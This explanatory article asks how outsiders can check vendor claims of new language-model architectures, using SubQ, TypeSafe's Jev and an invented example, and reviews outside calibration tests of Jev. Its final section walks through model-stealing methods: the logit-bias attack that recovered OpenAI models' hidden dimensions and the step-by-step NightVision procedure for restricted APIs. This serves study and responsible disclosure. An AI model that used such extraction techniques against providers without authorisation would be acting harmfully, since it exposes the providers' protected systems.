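# Can a vendor's claim of a new AI model architecture be verified without published evidence or open code?

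## What does a claim of a new architecture assert, and what would verify it?

The architecture of an AI model is the set of operations it applies to an input, their order, and how they connect. Almost all large language models share one architecture, the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. Companies have modified the transformer ever since, and occasionally one claims to have replaced it. Such a claim is hard to judge when the company keeps the design secret and sells only access to the model.

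Two product launches in 2026 raise the problem. In May, the startup Subquadratic presented SubQ. *Introducing SubQ*, by the company's chief executive (Dangel, 2026), calls it the first language model on a "fully subquadratic architecture". In September, TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, which *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026) describes as a model that returns typed answers with probabilities. Customers can try products like these without learning much about how they work internally.

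### From a text to the next token

A language model turns a text into a guess at what comes next. In a transformer that takes five steps.

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the model swaps every token for a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers.
2. The vectors go through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, the operation by which each token draws on other tokens. The layer scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.
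3. A feed-forward network, the other half of the layer, reworks each token's vector on its own.
4. After the last layer the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities.
5. A sampling program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again to get the token after that.

On a personal website, Lockwood describes a language model as a black box that takes in words and returns a table giving the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. Repeating this step produces long answers. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the example of someone completing a torn film script by asking such a machine for one word after another.

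Attention makes long inputs computationally demanding because it scores about n²/2 pairs of tokens for an input of n tokens. Doubling the input from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore raises the number of pairs from half a million to two million. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size state that the model updates at each new token, so computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. However, purely linear models may lose some of the ability to retrieve details from far back, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers and use linear attention in the rest.

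Architecture is only one part of an AI product. Another is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which depend on the training data and method. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave very differently. The serving software runs the model on the vendor's chips, groups customers' requests into batches and sometimes compresses the weights to save money. A customer sees the combined effect of all of these.

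### Five claims in one launch

Take an invented company, Wexcombe, and its invented model Plover, which answers questions about long contracts. Its launch post makes five claims:

1. **Behaviour:** Plover gets 91% of the questions in a contract benchmark right, answers in two seconds and costs a tenth of what rivals charge.
2. **Scaling:** its cost grows in proportion to the length of the contract, where a transformer's grows with the square.
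3. **Mechanism:** in place of attention it keeps a running memory of fixed size.
4. **Novelty:** no earlier language model worked this way.
5. **Credit:** the new design is the reason that Plover is cheap and accurate.

Real launch posts also combine these claims. In the launch post, Dangel reports benchmark scores, claims that compute grows linearly with input length, describes a redesigned attention, uses the word "first", and credits the architecture for all of it.

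Outsiders are best placed to test the model's behaviour. They need API access, which lets them send inputs to the hosted model and see its outputs, timing and price, and a set of questions that Wexcombe has never seen. Large customers already do this. In Anthropic's *Securing the frontier*, the chief technology officer of the software company JetBrains says it runs new models on large test sets drawn from its private code. A good score shows that the model works for that buyer at that time, but not whether a new architecture is the reason.

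Speed and price are especially weak evidence of a model's architecture. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured models with public weights that many companies host. Sending each request to a well-chosen host made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average than its developer's own service, and made Qwen3-32B 37.8% cheaper than the official price, with no change in nominal architecture. The team works for the company behind the routing service it measured, and it did not confirm that every host ran the exact released weights. Hosting alone would not easily explain a tenfold price gap like Plover's, but a smaller model or subsidies from investors could.

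Testing the scaling claim requires measurements over a wide range of input lengths, because a transformer's computation also grows almost linearly on short inputs. In a textbook layer whose vectors hold d numbers, an input of n tokens takes about 24nd² operations to process the tokens individually and about 4n²d for attention's comparisons between them. The two are equal at n = 6d, or roughly 25,000 tokens when d is 4,096. At that value of d, doubling a contract from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens multiplies the total by 2.15, close to the factor of 2 for a linear design, while doubling it from one million to two million multiplies the total by 3.95. Wexcombe would therefore have to allow tests with very long contracts, ideally on known hardware, since an outsider with API access sees only response times and prices, and Wexcombe can set the prices however it likes.

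Even if the curve is straight, Plover might still contain an ordinary transformer. Wexcombe could search each contract for the twenty most relevant paragraphs and pass only those to the model, so costs would barely rise with the contract's length. Questions that depend on the whole contract would expose a crude version of this trick, but correct answers would not show which architecture Plover uses.

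Similar answers would not show that two models use the same mechanism. Researchers can take a finished transformer, replace most of its attention layers with linear ones, and train it further to recover its performance. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) seeks to improve this procedure. To the extent that the recovery succeeds, the original and converted models give similar answers by different means. The direct evidence for a mechanism is the code and weights, together with some reason to believe that they are what the vendor sells.

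### "First" and "because"

Nobody can judge whether an architecture is new without knowing its mechanism, because a secret design can't be compared with earlier ones. When the mechanism is described, the comparison often shows that the design is less new than claimed. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) presented transformers whose attention needs only linear time and memory. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists linear designs such as Mamba and RWKV, hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, and sparse designs, which score only some pairs of tokens and go back to 2019. If Plover's fixed-size memory is a form of linear attention, Wexcombe was not the first to build one. It may have been the first to make one work on two-million-token contracts, but that would be a claim about behaviour.

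It makes sense to ask which part of a claimed new architecture is new, because most papers, even those considered highly novel, are not new in every contribution, according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026). The paper introduces an automated check that examines each claim separately, and it caught 97% of published papers that the researchers had reworded to look like new proposals. The same is probably true of new architectures, which may be only partly new. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), an automated search produced 1,773 designs, and the best 105 relied mostly on proven components such as gating and convolutions. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent models structurally close to GPT-2, from 2019.

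One earlier example would refute a claim to be first, but no search can fully confirm it, partly because some developers disclose little about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes architecture. Any of them might have built something like Plover years ago, so the most anyone could establish is that Wexcombe was the first to do it publicly.

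Credit is the hardest part, and it can fail even when the other four hold. Plover might be new, linear and accurate, and owe its accuracy to a superb collection of annotated contracts. To find out, someone has to run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes. The Russian company Yandex published a good example in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model whose weights it released. Yandex trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one change at a time:

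| Configuration | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Older data, Qwen3-Next architecture | 63.03 | |
| + new training data | 66.95 | 3.92 |
| + new architecture | 68.61 | 1.66 |
| + new training settings | 69.12 | 0.51 |

The new data contributed more than twice as much as the new architecture, which slightly lowered the average in mathematics. The baseline, Qwen3-Next, is itself a recent hybrid, so the results might have been different with a plain transformer as the baseline or with the changes made in a different order.

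Gains from different improvements also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training compute various improvements save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the main design before the transformer, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A vendor that combines the gains from its separate ablations can therefore overstate the total, even if every individual figure is real.

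Small mistakes in a comparison can also distort its result. In one experiment in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), researchers removed a component and started both versions from the same random seed, yet 53 of 140 shared blocks of weights began with different values. Copying the starting values across changed one estimate of how the component affected the benefit of a data treatment from −0.69 to +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The version without the component still performed worse overall. Careful comparisons hold as much constant as they can. For example, the models in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) share their training text and optimization recipe at each size and differ mainly in how they combine information across tokens. A table comparing Plover with rival products doesn't control for any of these factors.

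### Levels of disclosure

How much an outsider can verify depends on what the vendor shares. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) orders the options from fully closed to fully open, and most of the levels of access that matter for an architecture claim fall within that range.

| Level | What outsiders get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | Outputs for inputs that the vendor picked | That the model can produce such outputs |
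| API access (e.g. Claude 4) | Outputs, timing and price for inputs of their own | Behaviour, and scaling in part |
| Technical report | A description of the design, perhaps with the vendor's ablations | Novelty, if the description is true |
| Weights and code to run them (e.g. DeepSeek R1) | A model to run and take apart on their own machines | Behaviour, scaling and mechanism, and so novelty |
| Training code and data as well (e.g. OLMo) | The means to train the model again with one part swapped | Credit too, for those who can afford it |

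Vendors can release some parts of a model without releasing others. The Model Openness Framework, described in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), lists architecture, weights, training code and training data separately among its 17 components. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but Stanford CRFM's transparency index gave them 32 and 26 points out of 100, respectively. The mean across 13 companies was 41, down 17 points in a year, though the index had also become stricter.

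The last row of the table is less practical than it looks, because few outsiders can pay for even one training run on 2 trillion tokens. They can test the design at a smaller size, but then they have to argue that the result holds at full size.

### The case for secrecy, and against it

Wexcombe could reply that if it published Plover's design, a larger rival would copy it. Companies do adopt published designs. Yandex's model, for example, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a linear design from the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. In trials on smaller models, the switch raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Yandex's whole development process took roughly six months, so a startup with one good idea and few chips could lose its lead in that time.

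However, the argument depends on the credit claim. If the architecture accounts for most of the performance, publishing it would give competitors most of Wexcombe's advantage. If the data matter more, as they did in Yandex's comparison, a rival who copies the design gets the smaller share of the benefit, and Wexcombe risks less than it says. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. Wexcombe's silence is also weak evidence, because many established companies disclose nothing about their architectures, although most of them don't ask customers to pay for a new one.

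Wexcombe also replies that buyers need only results. This seems basically right for a law firm that tests Plover on its own contracts and can cancel next month, but the argument gets weaker as the commitment gets longer.

One reason is price. Li and colleagues write that API prices depend on architecture, operating costs, official reference prices and the provider's market positioning, among other things. Plover's low price can last if the model is cheap because it computes less, but probably not if Wexcombe is selling below cost to win customers. A customer can't tell which is true from the invoice.

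Knowing a model's architecture can also help a customer predict how it will develop. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as transformers to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters (individual weights), but the results show that a design's relative standing can change with scale. Hybrids may scale well. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports fitted curves that put hybrid designs consistently ahead of pure standard attention at equal training compute. A customer who knows that Plover is a hybrid can extrapolate from results like these, which isn't possible from its current score alone.

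Safety assessments also depend on the design, some more than others. A tester can ask any model for dangerous instructions and grade the answers. But methods that read a model's internal activations, or monitor the reasoning it writes out before answering, assume the model works in a particular way, so testers would have to validate them again for a new architecture. If Plover were instead a well-known open transformer with a search step in front, much of the existing safety testing of that transformer would apply to it, but customers who thought it was new would not know to look for those results.

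## What did TypeSafe claim for Jev, and how has it done in outside tests?

TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, announced Jev in September 2026 in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). Almeida had worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models good at following instructions, then spent two years building TypeSafe in secret. According to Almeida, Jev combines a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the answers to a request at once, and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Chatbots learn from rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Almeida says RLCD instead rewards calibrated probabilities, so that answers given with 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time.

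Almeida also claims that Jev is about as intelligent as existing language models on quick judgments, but roughly a hundred times faster and more efficient. He says it "can't" hallucinate. The company calls it a System One model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

### A request and its answer

Jev answers questions that have fixed sets of possible answers, and it never writes text. A customer sends it a list of these questions and a *state*, which can be any text or structured data. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the state on a rubric, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true.

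Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) includes a recorded example. The state is a support ticket from a customer whose third payout that week had bounced, and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev answered four questions about it in 0.45 seconds:

| Question | Type | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this: billing, technical, account or sales? | Choice | billing | 0.97 |
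| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | yes | 0.89 |
| Is the customer calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated or angry? | Score | frustrated | 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | no | 0.93 |

For the third question, Jev also returned an expected level of 2.34 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry). This is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a conventional language model from Google, took 1.38 seconds to give the same four answers as text.

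The probabilities are useful because a program can act on them. A help desk could automatically route every ticket where the answer has a probability above 0.9 and leave the rest to a person. This only works if answers with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times out of ten.

### What TypeSafe has published

TypeSafe has published documentation, a price, code libraries for calling the service and a list of the model's known weaknesses. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that it hasn't published the reward used in training, the training data or the architecture. Hume (2026) writes in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the company refuses to share its research, and instead tried to infer the design from 10,000 API calls.

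This doesn't seem to have changed since the launch. In October, *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of this kind, called Jev closed-source. In November, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) still described it only as "reportedly" transformer-based. There is no sign of a technical paper, a model card (a standard summary of how a model was built and tested), weights or model code.

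### Speed, price and valid answers

Almeida lists three claims that customers can easily verify: the speed of a call, its cost, and the absence of type errors, which are answers outside the format the customer defined.

Jev was as fast as claimed in two outside tests. Almeida promises responses in 70 to 500 milliseconds. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, asked Jev 27 questions about each of 195,857 police reports of car crashes and measured a median response time of 200 milliseconds. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured a mean of 360 milliseconds over 346,009 requests.

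Outside tests also support TypeSafe's list price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for 217.9 million tokens, which matches that price exactly. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) cleared a backlog of 9,081 uncertain product matches for 32 cents. However, the questions also count as input. In Rafe and Das's runs, the 27 questions used about 3,450 tokens per call and a typical crash report only 89, so almost all of the cost came from the questions.

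It is unclear whether Jev's price covers TypeSafe's costs. "We can't prove it isn't subsidized", Almeida writes, adding that only time will show whether the price is sustainable. Ibrahim and Zaki paid $0.027 per 1,000 texts for Jev and $0.043 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that any company can host. The gap is small enough that a smaller model of ordinary design that writes no output might reach Jev's price without a subsidy, though a subsidy remains possible.

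Nobody seems to have found a type error either. Ibrahim and Zaki got no invalid answers in 7,977 calls to Jev. Deußer and colleagues got an answer to every request except one, which exceeded the length limit.

But a model doesn't need a new architecture to avoid type errors. Deußer and colleagues got the same guarantee from two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each possible answer a single-token code, such as A or B, and ran the model once to get its probabilities for the next token. They kept only the probabilities of the valid codes and rescaled them to add up to one. A model used this way can't return an invalid answer, and it produces a probability for every option without writing any text.

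### "Can't hallucinate"

Jev can't invent a fifth support team, because it can only choose from the four the customer listed. It could still send the payout ticket to sales, which would be one of the four but the wrong team. If hallucinating means producing something outside the permitted options, Almeida is right. But people usually also use the word when a model confidently outputs information that isn't in a document, and Jev does that.

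Rafe and Das used Jev to check whether each crash report stated certain facts. When Jev classified a report as saying that someone had not worn a seat belt, human readers agreed only about 29% of the time. That estimate is rough because the human-labelled sample contained only five true cases, but two leading language models did much better on the same reports.

Jev's answers can also contradict each other. Among the 189,733 reports where it answered that there was no medical episode, it still picked a specific type of episode in 7,577 (4%) when another question asked for one. This can happen because Jev answers each question separately. Rafe and Das had to add a rule in their own code that discarded the second answer whenever the first was no.

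### TypeSafe's own evaluation

TypeSafe's best-known claim is that Jev is 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than leading language models. These figures come from the company's own tests on sample workflows. Ferreira (2026), in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, reported them as claims.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that TypeSafe judged the answers in these tests against the predictions of the largest and most expensive outside models. paddo identifies these models as GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. The evaluation therefore measures how closely Jev agrees with bigger models rather than how often it is right.

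This method avoids the slow work of collecting human labels, and it may suit a company that already uses GPT-6 and mainly wants to know how much would change if it switched. But it can't establish calibration. Suppose the large model gives 90% to a group of answers of which only 70% are right. A small model that copied those probabilities would get a perfect score despite being overconfident by 20 percentage points, while a model that correctly gave 70% would score lower. As paddo notes, TypeSafe published no calibration curve, which would have compared stated probabilities with actual accuracy.

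The multiples also depend heavily on the comparison. At the 0.45 seconds of the support ticket, a model 193.6 times slower than Jev would take 87 seconds, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38. Costs vary just as much. Ibrahim and Zaki had Jev and 19 language models label texts for social science research, and measured both the cost and the macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every label equal weight:

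| Model | Cost per 1,000 texts | Relative to Jev | Median macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.027 | 1 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.050 | 1.9 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.055 | 2.0 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.856 | 32 | 0.669 |

Fable 5.1, one of TypeSafe's reference models, cost about 290 times as much as Jev, so a multiple in the hundreds is fair for that comparison. But two open-weight models beat Jev's median score at about twice its cost, so the claim of similar intelligence at a hundredth of the cost doesn't hold for this kind of work.

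### How to measure calibration

Most outside tests of Jev's probabilities report the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a model's answers into bins by their stated probability. In each bin, the gap is the difference between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average stated probability in bin|

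Take 100 answers that fall into three bins:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.075, so the stated probabilities are off by 7.5 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has an ECE of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Comparing ECEs between datasets is also risky, because almost any model looks well calibrated on a dataset full of easy questions.

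### Too confident about bank messages and dice

Islam, a data engineer at the company Verne, tested Jev on 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset in which each message belongs to one of 77 categories. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%, and the ECE was 0.086. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right, but only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

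Islam corrected much of this error by fitting just one number, called a temperature, that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Fitting it on 50 labelled messages reduced the typical ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 hardly improved on that. But Jev had given the correct category a probability of exactly zero for 6.2% of the messages, and rescaling cannot change a zero.

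Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 3,076 Banking77 messages and got almost identical results, with 79.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.087. The numbers are therefore reliable for this dataset, though they may not apply to other data.

Islam quotes a GitHub issue describing a more unusual test, in which Jev had to predict rolls of a fair die. Jev picked face 1 in all 400 trials, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of them. A calibrated model would have given each face a probability of about 17%.

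Almeida promises calibrated probabilities with *all* answers, and the die test is a clear counterexample. Islam rightly calls it a stress test, and few customers will ask Jev about dice. But the failure may also matter in practice, since real support tickets and reports often don't contain the answer to the question either.

### Too cautious about car crashes

Rafe and Das found a different problem. They had three trained coders read 400 of the Texas crash reports and decide whether each mentioned things like alcohol, a phone or an animal on the road, which produced 2,416 usable labels. The state provided the data under an agreement, so Jev is less likely to have been trained on them than on a public benchmark.

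About 90% of the facts Jev flagged were in the reports, and it found about 91% of the facts the reports contained, for a combined F1 score of 0.908. One of two leading language models scored 0.059 higher on the same reports and the other scored about the same as Jev, although both had more context and more room to reason.

Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. Rafe and Das measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and above 1 when probabilities are too close to the middle. Jev's slope was 1.63. Its probabilities were also too high overall, averaging 4.8% for facts that were present 2.7% of the time. Adding them up to estimate how common a fact is would give a count about 80% too high.

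The ECE was 0.0231, far lower than for the bank messages, mainly because the answer to most of the questions was obviously "no". A correction fitted to the human labels cut it to 0.0069.

Part of the overcounting comes from an undocumented limit. Jev rounds its yes-or-no probabilities to two decimals and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest value is 0.01. If something occurs in one report out of a thousand, even the best possible answers on this scale would make it look about ten times as common as it is. This happened with pregnancy, where Jev's probability was above 50% in 0.12% of reports but averaged 1.18% overall.

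Only one of the two language models was well calibrated without correction, though both had to state their probabilities as text. Rafe and Das conclude that calibration depends on the individual model rather than its type. This weakens TypeSafe's argument that software needs a new kind of model to get trustworthy probabilities.

### Weaker at difficult judgments

Ibrahim and Zaki chose harder tasks, including recognizing political ideology, persuasion and empathy, on which even trained people disagree. They registered their hypotheses in advance and based their main results on 15 tasks.

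Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points. The comparison is a little unfair to Jev because it picks the best of 19 models separately for each task, using the same test items, but the gap is still large. The best model typically cost 44 times as much as Jev.

Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models. It beat 16 but lost to three of Anthropic's Claude models. Jev's median expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.157 and the best Claude model's was 0.066, although the language models had to state their confidence in words.

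Jev's results differed greatly between tasks, which the median doesn't show. Jev had the lowest ECE of all the models, 0.063, on dialect features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to struggle. On the empathy task, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 but got only 38% of those right, about what guessing would achieve. If a customer had tested Jev on dialect and then used its high-confidence empathy answers without review, most of those answers would have been wrong.

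The confidence scores can still be useful. Ibrahim and Zaki also tried keeping Jev's answers when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sending the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This was almost as accurate as Gemini alone (67.4% against 67.8% on the median task) at 56% of the cost. This is probably the best argument for buying Jev. It can be a cheap first filter even where it isn't good enough alone, as long as someone checks a sample of its answers for each new task.

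### The broadest test

Deußer and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 37 public datasets. They settled the wording of the questions before the main run and compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B on identical requests.

Jev did very well on simple judgments in common languages, such as whether a film review is positive (96.5%). It was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and more accurate than Gemma on all of them. Its multiple-choice answers were well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028. Jev did much worse when a request covered many rare labels at once, giving "yes" an average probability of 20.9% when the right figure was 4.1%.

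In its documentation, TypeSafe warns of several weaknesses, and the tests confirm some of them. English is Jev's main language, for example, and its accuracy on a reading test fell from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. Jev also did worse than Qwen in text games that require a long series of decisions. In one, it completed 35% of the household tasks, while Qwen completed 54.5%.

One result didn't fit TypeSafe's statement that Jev is weak at arithmetic. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev scored 94.3% in subjects that involve calculation and 91.3% in the others. Both open-weight models scored lower in the calculation subjects than in the others, and Jev did too on a similar Chinese exam.

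Deußer and colleagues suspected that Jev had seen the MMLU questions in training. They moved the right answers to different letters, but its accuracy stayed the same. When they hid the question and showed only the options, accuracy dropped to 31.5%, close to chance. So Jev had not just memorized letters or sets of options, but it could still have memorized questions together with their answers. They consider exposure in training the most plausible explanation, but can't confirm it without the training data. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, which they leave to others.

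### How far the tests reach

These tests show that Jev is fast and cheap, always returns a valid answer, and is accurate on many simple tasks. Its probabilities usually rank answers sensibly but are not reliably calibrated, so the strong form of the calibration claim is false.

None of this shows that Jev has a new architecture. Qwen also answers in a single step when researchers read its probabilities directly, and was about as well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.075 across 33 datasets against Jev's 0.074. An existing language model with a different output step can therefore offer most of what customers would find unusual about Jev. The programmer Simon Willison similarly describes Jev as a variant on the usual language model that returns numbers instead of text. As with Plover, though, similar behaviour doesn't establish how Jev works.

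Jev's lead over Qwen in accuracy is also weak evidence of a new architecture. The lead could come from the architecture, a larger model, better training data or RLCD, and Deußer and colleagues decline to attribute it to any of these. Only ablations could separate these causes, and only TypeSafe could run them on Jev itself, but it hasn't published any.

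## How much of a model's architecture can be inferred through its API?

The outside tests of Jev mostly measured whether its answers were right, but an API also reveals information unrelated to answer quality. Many APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, and these depend on the size of the model's internal vectors. How response times grow with input length also depends on the computation the model performs. Researchers have used both to work out design details that vendors kept secret.

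### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

In most language models, the last layer produces a vector of d numbers for the current token. Researchers call d the hidden dimension, and it is 4,096 in many models with seven or eight billion parameters. The model multiplies this vector, h, by a matrix W that has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list z of logits, one per token:

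z = Wh

The vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, is much larger than d, so the logits can't vary freely. Each list of logits is a sum of the d columns of W, weighted by h. All the lists therefore lie in the same space of at most d dimensions, however many prompts a tester sends.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a hidden dimension of 2. Its W has the rows (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "never". Three prompts give these logits:

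| Prompt | Hidden vector | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the last four columns, but can work out that row C equals row A plus twice row B. Any further prompt would add a row that is also a mixture of A and B, so the table never has more than two independent rows. This number is the table's rank, and here it equals the hidden dimension.

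In a full-size model, stacking the logits from n prompts also gives a table whose rank can't exceed d. Once n is larger than d, the rank normally stays at exactly d, unless some of the model's d directions are redundant.

Models round their numbers, which makes every row look slightly independent of the others. Testers therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and look for where these values drop sharply to near zero. APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. For any one prompt, the two differ only by a constant, which testers can remove by subtracting each row's average.

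### Results on commercial models in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models whose hidden dimensions were public, and the result was exact or off by one for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. So the method measures the dimensions a model uses, which can be slightly fewer than its designers gave it.

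The team then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a "logit bias" to raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushed them into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. The team could then subtract the bias to get the four tokens' original logits relative to that token's. Recovering the logits for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes about 25,000 requests per prompt, but finding the hidden dimension, d, requires only a few more than d logits per prompt.

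| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. This is about the strongest validation a method of this kind can get, since the testers didn't know the answers in advance.

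Carlini and colleagues also identified a small part of the architecture of ada and babbage. Transformers rescale each vector just before the output step, usually by one of two methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one direction. If the tester subtracts the average logits over all prompts, the rank falls by one for a model with LayerNorm and stays the same for a model with RMSNorm. The rank fell for both ada and babbage, indicating that they use LayerNorm. The test only distinguishes between two methods that researchers already knew about, so it couldn't have shown how an unknown method works.

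Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed much the same method but got a less certain result. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. They then inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known transformers with that dimension are about that size. These guesses are sensible for an ordinary transformer, but the measurement itself showed only that the dimension was at most about 4,650. The other conclusions relied on knowledge of other companies' models.

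The companies restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues notified them in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google made changes after the usual 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. A customer reported the effect in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A bias still influenced which token the model picked, but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't exposed.

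A vendor could also fake the result. Carlini and colleagues describe adding extra columns to W after training and feeding them random noise that is too weak to matter for the predictions but strong enough to look real. Using this method, they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

### NightVision and the hidden dimension

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents NightVision, a method for the more restricted APIs that most vendors now offer. It needs the log-probability of the one token the model picks, a temperature setting of 2 (which makes the choice of token more random) and the response time. From these it estimates the model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total number of parameters.

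The hidden dimension again comes from the rank of a table, but the table is much harder to fill. Each request reveals one cell, and the tester can't choose which. NightVision deals with this in five steps:

1. It searches for prompts after which almost any token could follow. Strings of five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille and emoji work well. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability, and raising the temperature cut this to 14%.
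2. It sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times and records every token that comes back, with its log-probability.
3. It arranges the results in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token, then deletes the rows and columns with the most gaps until no gaps remain.
4. It looks for the point where the variation between rows fades into rounding noise.
5. It rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128, because the hidden dimensions of real models are almost always multiples of powers of two.

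The fourth step is the weak one because NightVision's curve bends gradually, whereas Carlini and colleagues saw a sharp drop at the hidden dimension. For OLMo-3 7B, the bend was very close to the true value of 4,096. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same hidden dimension, the search range ended at 3,077 even with the largest budget, so NightVision couldn't have found the right value.

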